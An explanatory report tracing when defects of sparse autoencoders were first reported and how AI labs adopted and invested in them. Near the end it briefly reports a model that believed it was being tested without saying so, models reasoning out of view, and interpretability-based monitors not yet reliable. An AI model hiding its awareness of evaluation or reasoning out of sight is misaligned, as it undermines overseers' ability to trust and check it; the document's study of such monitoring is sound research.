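# When the defects of sparse autoencoders were first reported, and how that compares with the field's adoption of them

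## What a sparse autoencoder does, and how to date the first report of a defect

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity at each moment as a combination of a few parts drawn from a large set. Researchers hope that each part will mean something a person can recognise. SAEs belong to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs. They became the field's main tool between 2023 and 2025, and much of the field then reassessed them. Whether researchers were warned before they adopted SAEs depends on when the method's defects were first reported, which in turn depends on what counts as a first report.

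### Why researchers looked past single neurons

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and for each token every layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. In the parts of the model called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), each number is the output of one neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand the model by studying neurons one at a time. One neuron in the vision model Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and neurons with one recognisable meaning monosemantic.

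The explanation that led to SAEs is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in Arabic script". Under the superposition hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. A layer of 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. A network can use the extra directions if it tolerates some interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

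One of the toy networks had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always active, it represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, it represented more than two. Five directions spread evenly around a plane are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 adds about 0.31 to the reading of each neighbour. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes these false signals. But if both neighbours of an inactive feature are active together, their interference adds up to 0.62, and half of it remains after the subtraction. This seldom happens when each feature is rarely active.

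If models do work this way, we would expect polysemantic neurons, because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own. It would also mean that readable units exist but researchers have been looking for them along the wrong axes. SAEs are meant to find the right axes.

That premise is now in dispute. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the early vision examples, argued in October 2026 that superposition was the wrong explanation for them. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical case. Earlier that year, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse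 a basis as SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. It found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) disputes the neuron camp's view. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to predict almost as well as before. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. If the neuron camp turns out to be right, SAEs were a workaround for a smaller problem than it seemed. That would not change when their defects were first reported, or the fact that in 2023 most of the people who took up SAEs believed they had no readable neurons to use instead.

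### Encoder, decoder and loss

*Towards Monosemanticity*, which the AI company Anthropic published on 4 October 2023, is a good running example because its set-up is small and fully described. Bricken and colleagues trained a transformer (the standard kind of language model) with one layer and 512 MLP neurons on 100 billion tokens of text. They then ran it on 40 million passages and recorded the MLP activations at 250 tokens in each, which gave them 10 billion vectors of 512 numbers. They trained an SAE on just over 8 billion of these vectors, using each only once. They chose such a small model partly because it might have few enough features for a dictionary to cover, and partly because each SAE part has an almost linear effect on the predicted next token in a one-layer model, which makes the effect easy to work out.

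Call one of those vectors x. The SAE's encoder turns it into a longer list of numbers, f:

f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

Here E is a matrix of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU sets every negative number to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, a hidden unit of the SAE. (Older papers, this one included, call latents "features" or "neurons", which invites confusion with the properties the model represents and with the model's own neurons.) A latent works as a detector: it takes a weighted sum of the 512 inputs and stays at zero unless the sum passes a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector:

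x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is a direction of length 1 that belongs to one latent. To rebuild x, the decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, sums the results, and adds the offset c. The set of directions is called the dictionary, and its size is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron), and studied one with 4,096 most closely. The reconstruction error, x − x̂, is the difference between x and the rebuilt vector x̂.

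With more latents than neurons, there are endlessly many ways to rebuild the same x, and accuracy alone cannot pick out a meaningful one. So the training loss has a second term:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The squared error penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The L1 penalty is the sum of the m latents' activations, weighted by the coefficient λ. Raising λ makes fewer latents activate but worsens the reconstruction. Fixing the length of the directions stops the SAE from lowering the penalty without becoming sparser, which it could otherwise do by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) points this out for its own, very similar design.

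Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of latents active on a token. This differs from L1, the sum of the latents' activations. If a token activates one latent at 3 and another at 0.5, the sum is 3.5 and the count is 2. Researchers want a low count, but the count changes in jumps, which makes it hard to minimise with gradient-based training, so the original recipe penalises the sum instead. Later designs target the count more directly. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes two of them. TopK keeps only the k largest values, so L0 equals k by construction. JumpReLU zeroes anything below a learned threshold and penalises the number of latents that remain.

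An SAE is a fairly crude way to recover a long sparse list from a short dense one. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing, and solving it exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several better approximations but settled on the SAE because it can handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot use.

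The results were striking for the time. One latent responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which that latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation is high. The neuron that best matches it in activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages. One of the paper's authors scored 162 latents and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, and the median latent, judged at various strengths of activation, scored 12. There was only one rater and the model was tiny, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the rater's taste.

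### What counts as a defect

The loss trains an SAE to reconstruct activation vectors using few active latents. It doesn't measure whether those latents are meaningful or what the language model does with its activations, but SAE users care about both. Bricken and colleagues wanted to be able to say when each latent activates, to describe its effects on the rest of the model in a way consistent with when it activates, and to have the latents together account for a significant portion of what the layer does. Users could then monitor a model for a worrying feature, or change its behaviour predictably by turning a feature up or down.

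They also looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was succeeding, and found none that satisfied them. Instead, they read examples by hand, counted how many latents were in use and how often, checked the reconstruction loss, and tested on toy problems where they knew the answer. So an SAE can do well on its loss and still disappoint, and nobody had an agreed measure for detecting this.

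A defect, then, is a systematic gap between what an SAE does and what its users want from it. "Systematic" rules out a botched training run or one odd latent. Five defects have mattered most:

- Dead latents never activate over a large sample of data, so part of the dictionary is wasted.
- Loss degradation is the drop in the language model's predictive accuracy when researchers splice in the SAE's reconstruction, that is, put it in place of the true activations and let the model run on.
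- Dark matter is the part of the activations that the reconstructions leave unexplained.
- Feature splitting happens when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent from a smaller dictionary.
- Feature absorption happens when a general latent stays silent on cases it should cover, because a more specific latent has taken over its direction there.

Because the definition of a defect depends on what users want, the same behaviour can be a defect to one person and a convenience to another. Splitting, the clearest example, is harmless to someone who wants to describe the model at an adjustable level of detail, but a serious problem for someone who wants to identify the parts the model itself uses.

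### Four stages, and the documents that count

A defect usually has more than one correct discovery date. It is observed when someone describes an instance of it in writing, measured when someone quantifies how common or how large it is, named when someone gives it the term the field later adopts, and explained when someone gives a mechanism by which training produces it. These events can happen in any order, and different people can report them in different documents.

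The choice of stage matters because each one would have warned a different audience. A passing observation deep in a long paper reaches only specialists who read closely. A measurement lets outsiders judge how much to worry. A name lets people search for the problem and list it among a paper's limitations. Writers will be tempted to use the observation date if they want to show that the field ignored its warnings, or the date of the name if they want to excuse the field.

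A defect can be observed a year before it is named. Feature absorption was named in September 2024, but in October 2023 Bricken and colleagues had already reported that their Arabic-script latent failed to activate on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and that a different Arabic-script latent activated in exactly those places. They interpreted this as several latents jointly representing a script, which was reasonable given one example. Recognising a general failure requires more cases, a way to count them, and usually some prior idea of what the correct behaviour would have been. Once a defect has a name, it is also easy to read it into older papers. An early passage therefore counts as an observation only if it describes the behaviour in words, not if the pattern merely appears in a chart without comment.

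A first report can appear in a paper, a dated forum post or an informal research update from a laboratory. It need not be peer reviewed, because the test is what people could have read at the time, and much of the early work on SAEs appeared on forums such as LessWrong well before it reached a journal or conference. The report must be about SAEs, though. A general theorem on sparse coding might have let a reader predict a defect, but the defect isn't reported until someone connects the theorem to SAEs.

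A paper is dated by its first version, but a claim added in a revision takes the revision's date. Researchers in this field post preprints and then revise them under the same title, so readers tend to see the latest text under the earliest date. The paper by Engels and colleagues dates from October 2024 but was revised in March 2025, and a sentence found only in the revision dates from 2025. Even a few weeks can matter. Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023, and one revision is dated 4 October 2023, the day *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared. A remark in that revision dates from September only if the first version also contains it.

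Private knowledge is harder to account for, because the groups working on SAEs talked to each other before they published. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, the December 2022 forum post in which that AI safety company first tried SAEs on a language model, thanks Trenton Bricken for comments ten months before Bricken's own paper came out. People in these groups probably knew of some defects earlier than the public record shows. But outsiders could neither check that knowledge nor act on it, and it rarely comes with a date, so it can't be used to date a defect. A public date is best read as the latest date by which someone knew of the defect. This leaves a real gap, because some of the largest investors in SAEs were laboratories with private results of their own.

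A sixth, smaller defect shows how the rule applies. In a comment under the Conjecture post, Lee Sharkey, who later supervised the work of Cunningham and colleagues, argued that the L1 penalty must make SAEs set their activations systematically too low, because the penalty grows with their size. Sharkey added that people had seen this happen "in private correspondence". Another commenter gave an example. Suppose an SAE with one latent has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its guess. Guessing 2 gives a loss of 0 + 2 = 2. Guessing 1.5 gives 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, the lowest loss possible, so training will settle on 1.5 instead of the correct answer.

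That exchange explains the defect but doesn't measure or name it. Neither commenter gave a figure from a real SAE or used the term "feature shrinkage", which Engels and colleagues use. The private sightings count as an observation only from the moment Sharkey mentioned them in public, and any earlier public document would replace the exchange as the first report. Sharkey's comment discusses *Towards Monosemanticity*, so it was written no earlier than October 2023. The date at the top of the page is December 2022, and citing the comment by that date would place the explanation at least ten months too early.

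## What "field-wide adoption" and "major investment" mean, with dates

The field adopted SAEs over about a year and a half, and "adoption" covers at least five different things. Researchers read about the method and tried it. Laboratories declared it a priority, hired people, and devoted computing power to it. Later, outside investors put money into companies that used it. Each kind of adoption has its own date, so a defect reported in January 2024 came too late to warn the people who first tried SAEs, but months before anyone published a very large training run. "Major investment" means a commitment of staff, computing power or money well beyond exploratory work, and it has several plausible dates.

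### Attention and replication

Conjecture's researchers tried an SAE on a language model in December 2022, but later papers usually trace the method to Cunningham and colleagues and to Bricken and colleagues, who published in September and October 2023. By April 2024, the main groups were checking each other's work in detail. That month, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported on a remedy for dead latents that Anthropic had proposed in January. It did worse than the older remedy, so the team modified it until the two were about equal. The team also tried several training changes that Anthropic had suggested in February, and kept one. Groups that test each other's training settings this often are probably using the method every day.

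Anthropic's team was also following other groups. Its *Circuits Updates* (2024), informal notes from April, recommended work by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had trained SAEs throughout a 70-million-parameter model and traced which latents combine to produce a given behaviour. When OpenAI's researchers published their own SAEs in June 2024, they used a method from the same notes for working out how much an SAE improves with more computing.

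By spring 2024, researchers at three leading AI laboratories were interested in SAEs. Their activity shows that people found the method promising, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone had invested in it, because one person can replicate a small SAE on a small budget.

### Declared priorities

When Anthropic's researchers announced *Towards Monosemanticity* in October 2023, they wrote that for the first time they felt "the next primary obstacle to interpreting large language models is engineering rather than science". They said the next challenge was to scale the method from their one-layer model to frontier models many times larger. This was a statement about where to put resources, because the sensible response to an engineering obstacle is to hire engineers and run bigger jobs, rather than the small experiments that a scientific obstacle would require.

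*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) describes scaling SAEs as "a major priority" of Anthropic's team since the earlier paper. The team was looking back on a success, so this account may make the plan sound tidier than it was, but it is the best public evidence of when the laboratory committed to scaling SAEs.

The science was less settled than the October statement implied, and at least some of the people scaling SAEs knew that the underlying theory could be wrong. In the April 2024 notes, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed the concern that latents might be meaningful to people without being what the model computes with. Lindsey set a latent's activation to zero, or doubled it, and compared the damage to the model's predictions with the damage from other changes of the same size. Changing latents generally did more damage, which was encouraging, though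 Lindsey called the results preliminary. In the same notes, Tom Henighan compared the superposition hypothesis to caloric theory, which wrongly treated heat as a fluid but still led to useful discoveries. Henighan wrote that superposition "may very well be" disproven but was worth using anyway.

In its April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's team was equally explicit about its two main goals, which were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The second goal implies that basic questions were still open, so DeepMind's researchers seem to have been less sure than Anthropic's that the remaining work was engineering. OpenAI's SAE work came from its Superalignment Interpretability team. The public record of that work starts with the finished paper in June, so it includes no declared priority that can be dated.

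### Staff

The only useful headcount comes from a recruitment notice in Anthropic's April 2024 notes. Chris Olah and colleagues estimated that mechanistic interpretability had "perhaps 50 full time positions" worldwide, 17 of them on Anthropic's team. The team had hired ten people in 2023, was still hiring, and expected to grow substantially through 2024 and into 2025.

These posts are in mechanistic interpretability, though, and SAEs were only part of that work. Anthropic's main interpretability teams at the time worked on dictionary learning (the family of methods that includes SAEs), attention and circuits. *Towards Monosemanticity* came out when three-quarters of 2023 had passed, so many of that year's ten hires may have joined before there was a published result to scale. When Anthropic's researchers announced the paper, they described interpretability as one of the company's longest-term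 research bets, which suggests the hiring would have gone ahead in some form without SAEs.

In a field of about 50 people, two team leads who choose the same goal can redirect a large part of the field without persuading anyone else. People also moved. For example, Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the September 2023 paper, was writing for Anthropic's notes by April 2024. So when adoption of SAEs seemed field-wide in 2024, that partly reflected a few decisions at a few employers, which makes it weaker evidence that 50 people independently judged that the method worked.

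### Computing power

If everything else stays fixed, the compute needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of latents times the number of training steps, so ten times as many latents and ten times as many steps take a hundred times as much compute. Researchers also have to run the language model over billions of tokens to collect the activations.

In April 2024 Anthropic's team published a study of how best to use a given amount of compute to train an SAE. The researchers trained many small SAEs, found the lowest loss they could reach with each amount of compute, and looked for trends they could extend to larger runs. Language model developers call such trends scaling laws and use them to plan expensive training runs. A team that only wanted to run a few more small experiments would have had little use for them. The researchers also said they could already train dictionaries with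 "single digit millions" of latents without trouble.

The first very large published run followed on 21 May. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. The largest had 256 times as many latents as the largest SAE in *Towards Monosemanticity*. The SAEs took their input from the middle of the model, in the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. The team chose the residual stream partly to save money, because it has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer.

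The paper's results help explain why it drew people in. One latent responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, though the SAE trained only on text. Others respond to security flaws in code, to flattery and to deception. Fewer than 300 of up to 34 million latents are active on an average token. Anthropic did not disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't work out what the runs cost. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, so some of the spending was wasted.

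*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) followed on 6 June with a 16-million-latent SAE, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4 over 40 billion tokens. The paper plots the compute used in its scaling experiments as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, on an axis marked from one billionth to one hundred-thousandth. Collecting the activations from GPT-4 probably took additional compute. Even so, the training run was tiny compared with GPT-4's own, though enormous for interpretability research. A "major investment" in SAEs therefore means one that was major by the standards of a small field.

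Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is the best documented of the large projects. Google DeepMind announced it on 31 July in *Gemma Scope* (2024), and Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described it in full in August in a paper of the same name (2024). The other two laboratories had each trained very large SAEs at one point in one commercial model. DeepMind's team trained smaller ones at every layer of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and added a few for the 27B version. In each layer, they trained SAEs at three sites: the output of the attention part (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. Two SAE sizes at every site in the 2B model's 26 layers and the 9B model's 42 make 408 SAEs. The team also trained versions at different levels of sparsity, and released more than 2,000 SAEs in total.

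| Work | Published | Model studied | Part of the model covered | Largest dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4 October 2023 | One-layer transformer | Its MLP layer | 131,072 latents |
| Templeton and colleagues | 21 May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Residual stream, halfway through | About 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | 6 June 2024 | GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million |
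| Lieberum and colleagues | 31 July 2024 (release) | Gemma 2 | Every layer of the 2B and 9B models, a few of the 27B | About 1 million |

Lieberum and colleagues say the project used over 20% of the computing needed to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The July announcement says it used about 15% of the computing needed to train Gemma 2 9B. Both figures can be right if Gemma 2 9B needed at least a third more computing than GPT-3, which is plausible for a model four years newer. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, which it compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia. It estimates that keeping the activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as generating them again.

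Most of the expense came from training many SAEs. Eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 tokens for a dictionary of 131,000 latents in 45 milliseconds. At that speed, training one such SAE on 8 billion tokens takes about a day. A well-funded university group could afford to train one SAE, but only a company with its own data centres could train thousands.

DeepMind's team, Lieberum and colleagues, made this investment while calling SAEs "still an immature technique". They listed validating SAEs among the open problems and noted that researchers had no agreed measure of a good one. They thought outsiders could solve such problems faster if they didn't have to train the SAEs themselves.

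### Open tools and outside money

Until summer 2024, outsiders could read about the largest SAEs but could do little with them, because they were trained on closed models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Gao and colleagues released their training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small (an open model from 2019) and a viewer for browsing latents, including those of the GPT-4 SAE. The release was useful, but studying how a latent affects a model's behaviour requires access to the model, and GPT-2 small is not very capable.

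Gemma Scope removed most of that barrier. DeepMind released the SAEs' weights under a permissive licence, along with a tutorial and Mishax, the software it used to inspect the models. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents, hosted a browser demonstration. From 31 July 2024, a student could examine SAEs at every layer of a fairly modern language model without training any. If "field-wide adoption" means that anyone in the field could use SAEs on a serious model at little cost, this is the best date for it. But it is a poor guide to how much everyone else invested, because Google had paid the largest share of the cost.

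Venture capital came later. On 17 April 2025, Goodfire, an interpretability start-up whose early tools relied on SAEs, announced in *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* that it had raised $50 million less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures led the round, and Anthropic took part. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, which Goodfire published on 5 February 2026, reports a further $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

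The investors who put in that $200 million bought shares in Goodfire, which promises to make AI models understandable by whatever means work, so the sum doesn't measure spending on SAEs. By November 2026, Goodfire researchers Tigges and colleagues were arguing for studying neurons directly instead of learned dictionaries. The funding rounds are better read as evidence that SAEs had helped make interpretability look like a viable business.

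### Four candidate dates for the major investment

The earliest candidate is October 2023, when Anthropic's team made scaling a priority. It is the only candidate that dates a decision instead of its results, and Anthropic had the largest known team in the field. However, the evidence comes only from Anthropic's own statements, which give no budget. A priority is also arguably not yet an investment, since a team can drop it after a month, having spent little.

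The evidence for April 2024 is broader. By then two laboratories had publicly committed to scaling SAEs, and Anthropic had published its headcount, its hiring plans and its study of how to use larger computing budgets. A reader at the time would have concluded that a large investment was under way, although these documents contain no total for money or computing.

The evidence of investment is strongest for 21 May to 31 July 2024, because the large dictionaries exist and DeepMind's team disclosed how much computing its own required. These dates suit a reader who wants proof of expenditure, but the decisions to invest came earlier, since the laboratories had to finish the work before publishing it.

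The remaining date is 17 April 2025, when Goodfire announced its $50 million round. It fits the narrower claim that investors outside the laboratories ignored published warnings, but not a claim about researchers, because Google DeepMind's team had already announced in March 2025 that it was giving SAEs lower priority.

Laboratories commit to projects before they publish, so a publication date is only the latest date by which a laboratory had committed itself. Templeton and colleagues report that their team changed its priorities more than seven months before their paper appeared. Gao and colleagues cite that paper in one they posted 16 days later, far too soon for OpenAI to have begun its project in response. DeepMind's team stated its goal in April and released Gemma Scope in July. A warning in early May 2024 could have changed how Anthropic's researchers described their results, but it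 could hardly have stopped them from training the SAEs.

Anthropic probably committed itself to sparse autoencoders in October 2023 and spent heavily on them over the following winter and spring, and DeepMind probably committed itself by April 2024. These dates are the right ones for judging whether the laboratories had been warned. Summer 2024 is a fairer date for researchers elsewhere, who mostly took up what the laboratories released. Earlier dates favour the laboratories over their critics, because fewer defects were public by then.

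### Where SAEs stand in late 2026

SAEs are still in use, but they are no longer the main priority of the two laboratories that made the clearest commitments to them. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, described how DeepMind's team had moved over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to problems more directly relevant to safety. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* still presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters, a more complete set than the original Gemma Scope, but says the team had "deprioritized fundamental research" on such tools. A laboratory can therefore spend heavily on SAEs after they stop being a research priority, and Anthropic's team had made them a priority before its largest expense on them.

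Anthropic now uses newer methods for some of the tasks that researchers once hoped SAEs would handle. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that, like an SAE, rebuilds activations from a simpler description, but the description is text. One copy of a language model turns an activation vector into a passage of text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original. A person can read the text directly, instead of guessing what a latent means from the examples that activate it. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

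Research on SAEs has continued alongside this. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, members of the company's fellowship programme presented a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE, and called SAEs "a valuable tool". The only item in the October 2026 update was about a different technique, an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model is representing.

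SAEs also compete with the neurons they were supposed to replace. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested single neurons on tasks for which researchers usually train a tool. At spotting harmful text, single neurons mostly beat searches by keyword or by similarity, but they usually lost to classifiers that had learned from labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. If these results hold up, a user who wants a quick detector or a way to steer a model has less reason to train an SAE. Sparsity was one of the main things SAEs were meant to provide, but Tigges and colleagues found that in one recent Qwen model they could delete the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass and raise the loss by only 2.9%.

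On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its overall priorities had changed (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, which was why it had scaled SAEs. Over the past year it had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey's reasons include that models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating, and that they can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Translation tools now form the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on its models in production, although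 the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

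## Dead latents: first seen in December 2022

A dead latent is one that never activates over a large sample of data. It takes up memory and computing power but adds nothing to any reconstruction. Researchers reported dead latents before the other four defects, though at first only in artificial data.

### How a latent dies and why it stays dead

Each training example on which a latent's weighted sum passes its threshold pushes the latent's activation up or down. Write e for the reconstruction error x − x̂ and d for the latent's direction. Raising the activation slightly changes the loss at the rate

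λ − 2(d · e)

The λ comes from the L1 penalty, and d · e measures how much of the reconstruction error lies along the latent's direction. Training strengthens the latent on that example if 2(d · e) exceeds λ and weakens it otherwise. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to most errors. If a latent starts in a random direction, d · e is therefore usually too small to offset the penalty, and training weakens the latent.

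Each weakening lowers the weighted sum on similar inputs, so the latent activates on fewer of them, and eventually perhaps on none. Small changes to its encoder weights then leave its output at zero, so their gradient is zero. The gradient for its decoder direction is also zero, because it is proportional to the latent's activation. Nothing in the loss now acts on the latent, not even the L1 penalty that helped to deactivate it. It can become active again only by accident, for example if training moves the offset c that all latents share far enough to raise its weighted sum above zero.

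The sample size is a matter of convention. Bricken and colleagues looked back over about 100 million activation vectors during training, while Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used 10 million tokens. The choice affects whether latents that activate very rarely count as dead. A latent that activates on one token in ten million has about a 37% chance of not activating in a sample of 10 million tokens. Over 100 million tokens, it will almost certainly activate at least once and count as alive.

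Many SAEs contain large numbers of latents that activate extremely rarely. Bricken and colleagues called them the "ultralow density cluster", where density is the share of tokens on which a latent is active. In one of their dictionaries, the latents fell into two groups, centred on densities of about 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000. Almost all of the latents in the denser group had a recognisable meaning, but almost none in the ultralow group did. Ultralow latents still activate and receive gradients, so they are not dead, but they are no more useful than dead latents for understanding the model.

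### The experiments of December 2022

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge described dead latents in Conjecture's December 2022 post. They called them "dead neurons", an existing term for such units in any ReLU network, and explained that a unit with zero activation receives no gradient. They did not explain why latents die in the first place.

Most of the post is about artificial data. The researchers wanted to know whether an SAE recovers the features behind its data or just finds another way to reconstruct the data, and they could only check this if they knew the features. They drew random directions to serve as features, twice as many as the space had dimensions, and made each data point by adding a few of them together at random strengths. For realism, they made some features more common than others and some likely to occur together. After training an SAE, they found the dictionary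 direction most similar to each true feature and averaged the similarities.

The SAE recovered the features almost completely when the L1 coefficient λ was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten, even if the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. But calculating this score requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model. The researchers therefore proposed three other signs that they had chosen the right settings, one of which was dead latents.

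With the artificial data, dead latents almost never appeared when the dictionary had no more latents than the data had features. They appeared when the dictionary or the penalty was too large. The largest dictionary and penalty that together produced no dead latents were also among the settings that recovered the features best. So the first people to report dead latents saw them as useful. A researcher could enlarge the dictionary until latents began to die, and conclude that it had room for every feature.

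For the test on a real model, the researchers trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and applied SAEs to its MLP activations. No latents died, even in the largest dictionaries. Taken at face value, this meant that a model with only 256 residual stream dimensions was representing more than 100,000 features. The researchers told readers to take the result "with a very heavy pinch of salt" and said noise in the data might explain it instead.

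In a later comment on the post, Sharkey strongly suspected that the language-model SAEs had not trained for long enough. Sharkey also regretted dividing the L1 penalty by the number of latents, which weakens the penalty as the dictionary grows. Either mistake could have hidden the defect, because latents take time to die and a weaker penalty kills fewer of them. Bricken and colleagues later found that training for too many steps increased the number of dead latents. The December 2022 post was the first report of dead latents in SAEs, but it would have led readers to think that SAEs trained on language models didn't have the problem.

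### Language models in autumn 2023

Cunningham and colleagues corrected that impression in an appendix. Their SAEs worked well on the residual stream, but in the MLP layers many latents never activated on any of the text. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for an automated method to interpret. That leaves fewer usable latents than neurons, which defeats the purpose of the larger dictionary. The early layers did better, and so did SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights. The passage is in the revision of 4 October 2023, so it was written by then.

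Their figure includes rarely active latents as well as dead ones, because the automated method skipped any latent that varied on fewer than 20 of 50,000 text fragments. The measurement is rough, but it was enough to show that the problem was large.

Bricken and colleagues published on the same day and treated dead latents as a routine difficulty with a known remedy, which they called resampling. They applied it four times, at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 out of a million:

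1. They listed every latent that had not activated in the previous 12,500 steps.
2. They ran the SAE on 819,200 activation vectors and recorded its loss on each.
3. For each dead latent they drew one of these vectors at random, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss, so that badly reconstructed vectors came up most often.
4. They made that vector, scaled to length 1, the latent's new direction in the decoder. They gave the encoder a much shorter copy, so that the latent would at first activate only weakly.
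5. They cleared the optimiser's stored information about the weights they had changed.

Resampling lowered the total loss and produced more latents in the interpretable group. It also caused sudden jumps in the loss, and training broke down if the researchers resampled too often. Resampling was also poorly suited to ultralow latents, because a latent that activates on one token in ten million would do so about ten times in the 12,500-step window and so would not be resampled. Bricken and colleagues noticed that longer training killed more of the ultralow latents, and warned that a count of dead latents misses those that are "de facto dead".

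When Michal Aharon, Michael Elad and Alfred Bruckstein introduced the dictionary-learning algorithm K-SVD in 2006, they suggested replacing a little-used dictionary element with the data point that the dictionary represented worst. Gao and colleagues cite the algorithm, and Anthropic's researchers did something similar 17 years later. K-SVD doesn't count as an earlier report of dead latents, because it is a different algorithm with no ReLU and no vanishing gradient, but specialists in dictionary learning had good reason to expect unused elements.

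Neel Nanda, then outside Anthropic, replicated Bricken and colleagues' main results on another one-layer model, and they published a summary with their paper. Nanda found no dead latents, but about 60% of the latents activated on fewer than one token in 10,000 and formed an ultralow cluster. By Nanda's account, the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4% dead latents and 7% ultralow ones. Nanda had used a simpler form of resampling, with random new weights, and thought this might explain the difference.

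Nanda also found that the ultralow latents had nearly identical encoder directions, so 95% of them activated together on one input, but their decoder directions were all different. A second SAE, trained from a different random start, also had a cluster of latents with this encoder direction. Bricken and colleagues believed that the cluster was an artefact of training, whereas Nanda took the repetition as a sign that it reflected something real in the language model. When Nanda tried to force a new SAE to avoid the shared direction, a cluster formed around a different one.

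### Diagnosis and repair

In Anthropic's February 2024 notes, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan proposed an explanation for the shared direction, in which ultralow latents are those whose decoder directions never became useful. Whenever such a latent activates, training pushes it down, and its weights on most of the model's neurons shrink towards zero. The exceptions are its weights on a few neurons that are only weakly active over the whole dataset. Because the SAE subtracts the offset c before encoding, each of these neurons gives the encoder almost the same nonzero number on every input. A weight of the opposite sign makes that neuron's contribution a constant negative, so the latent is harder to activate on any input.

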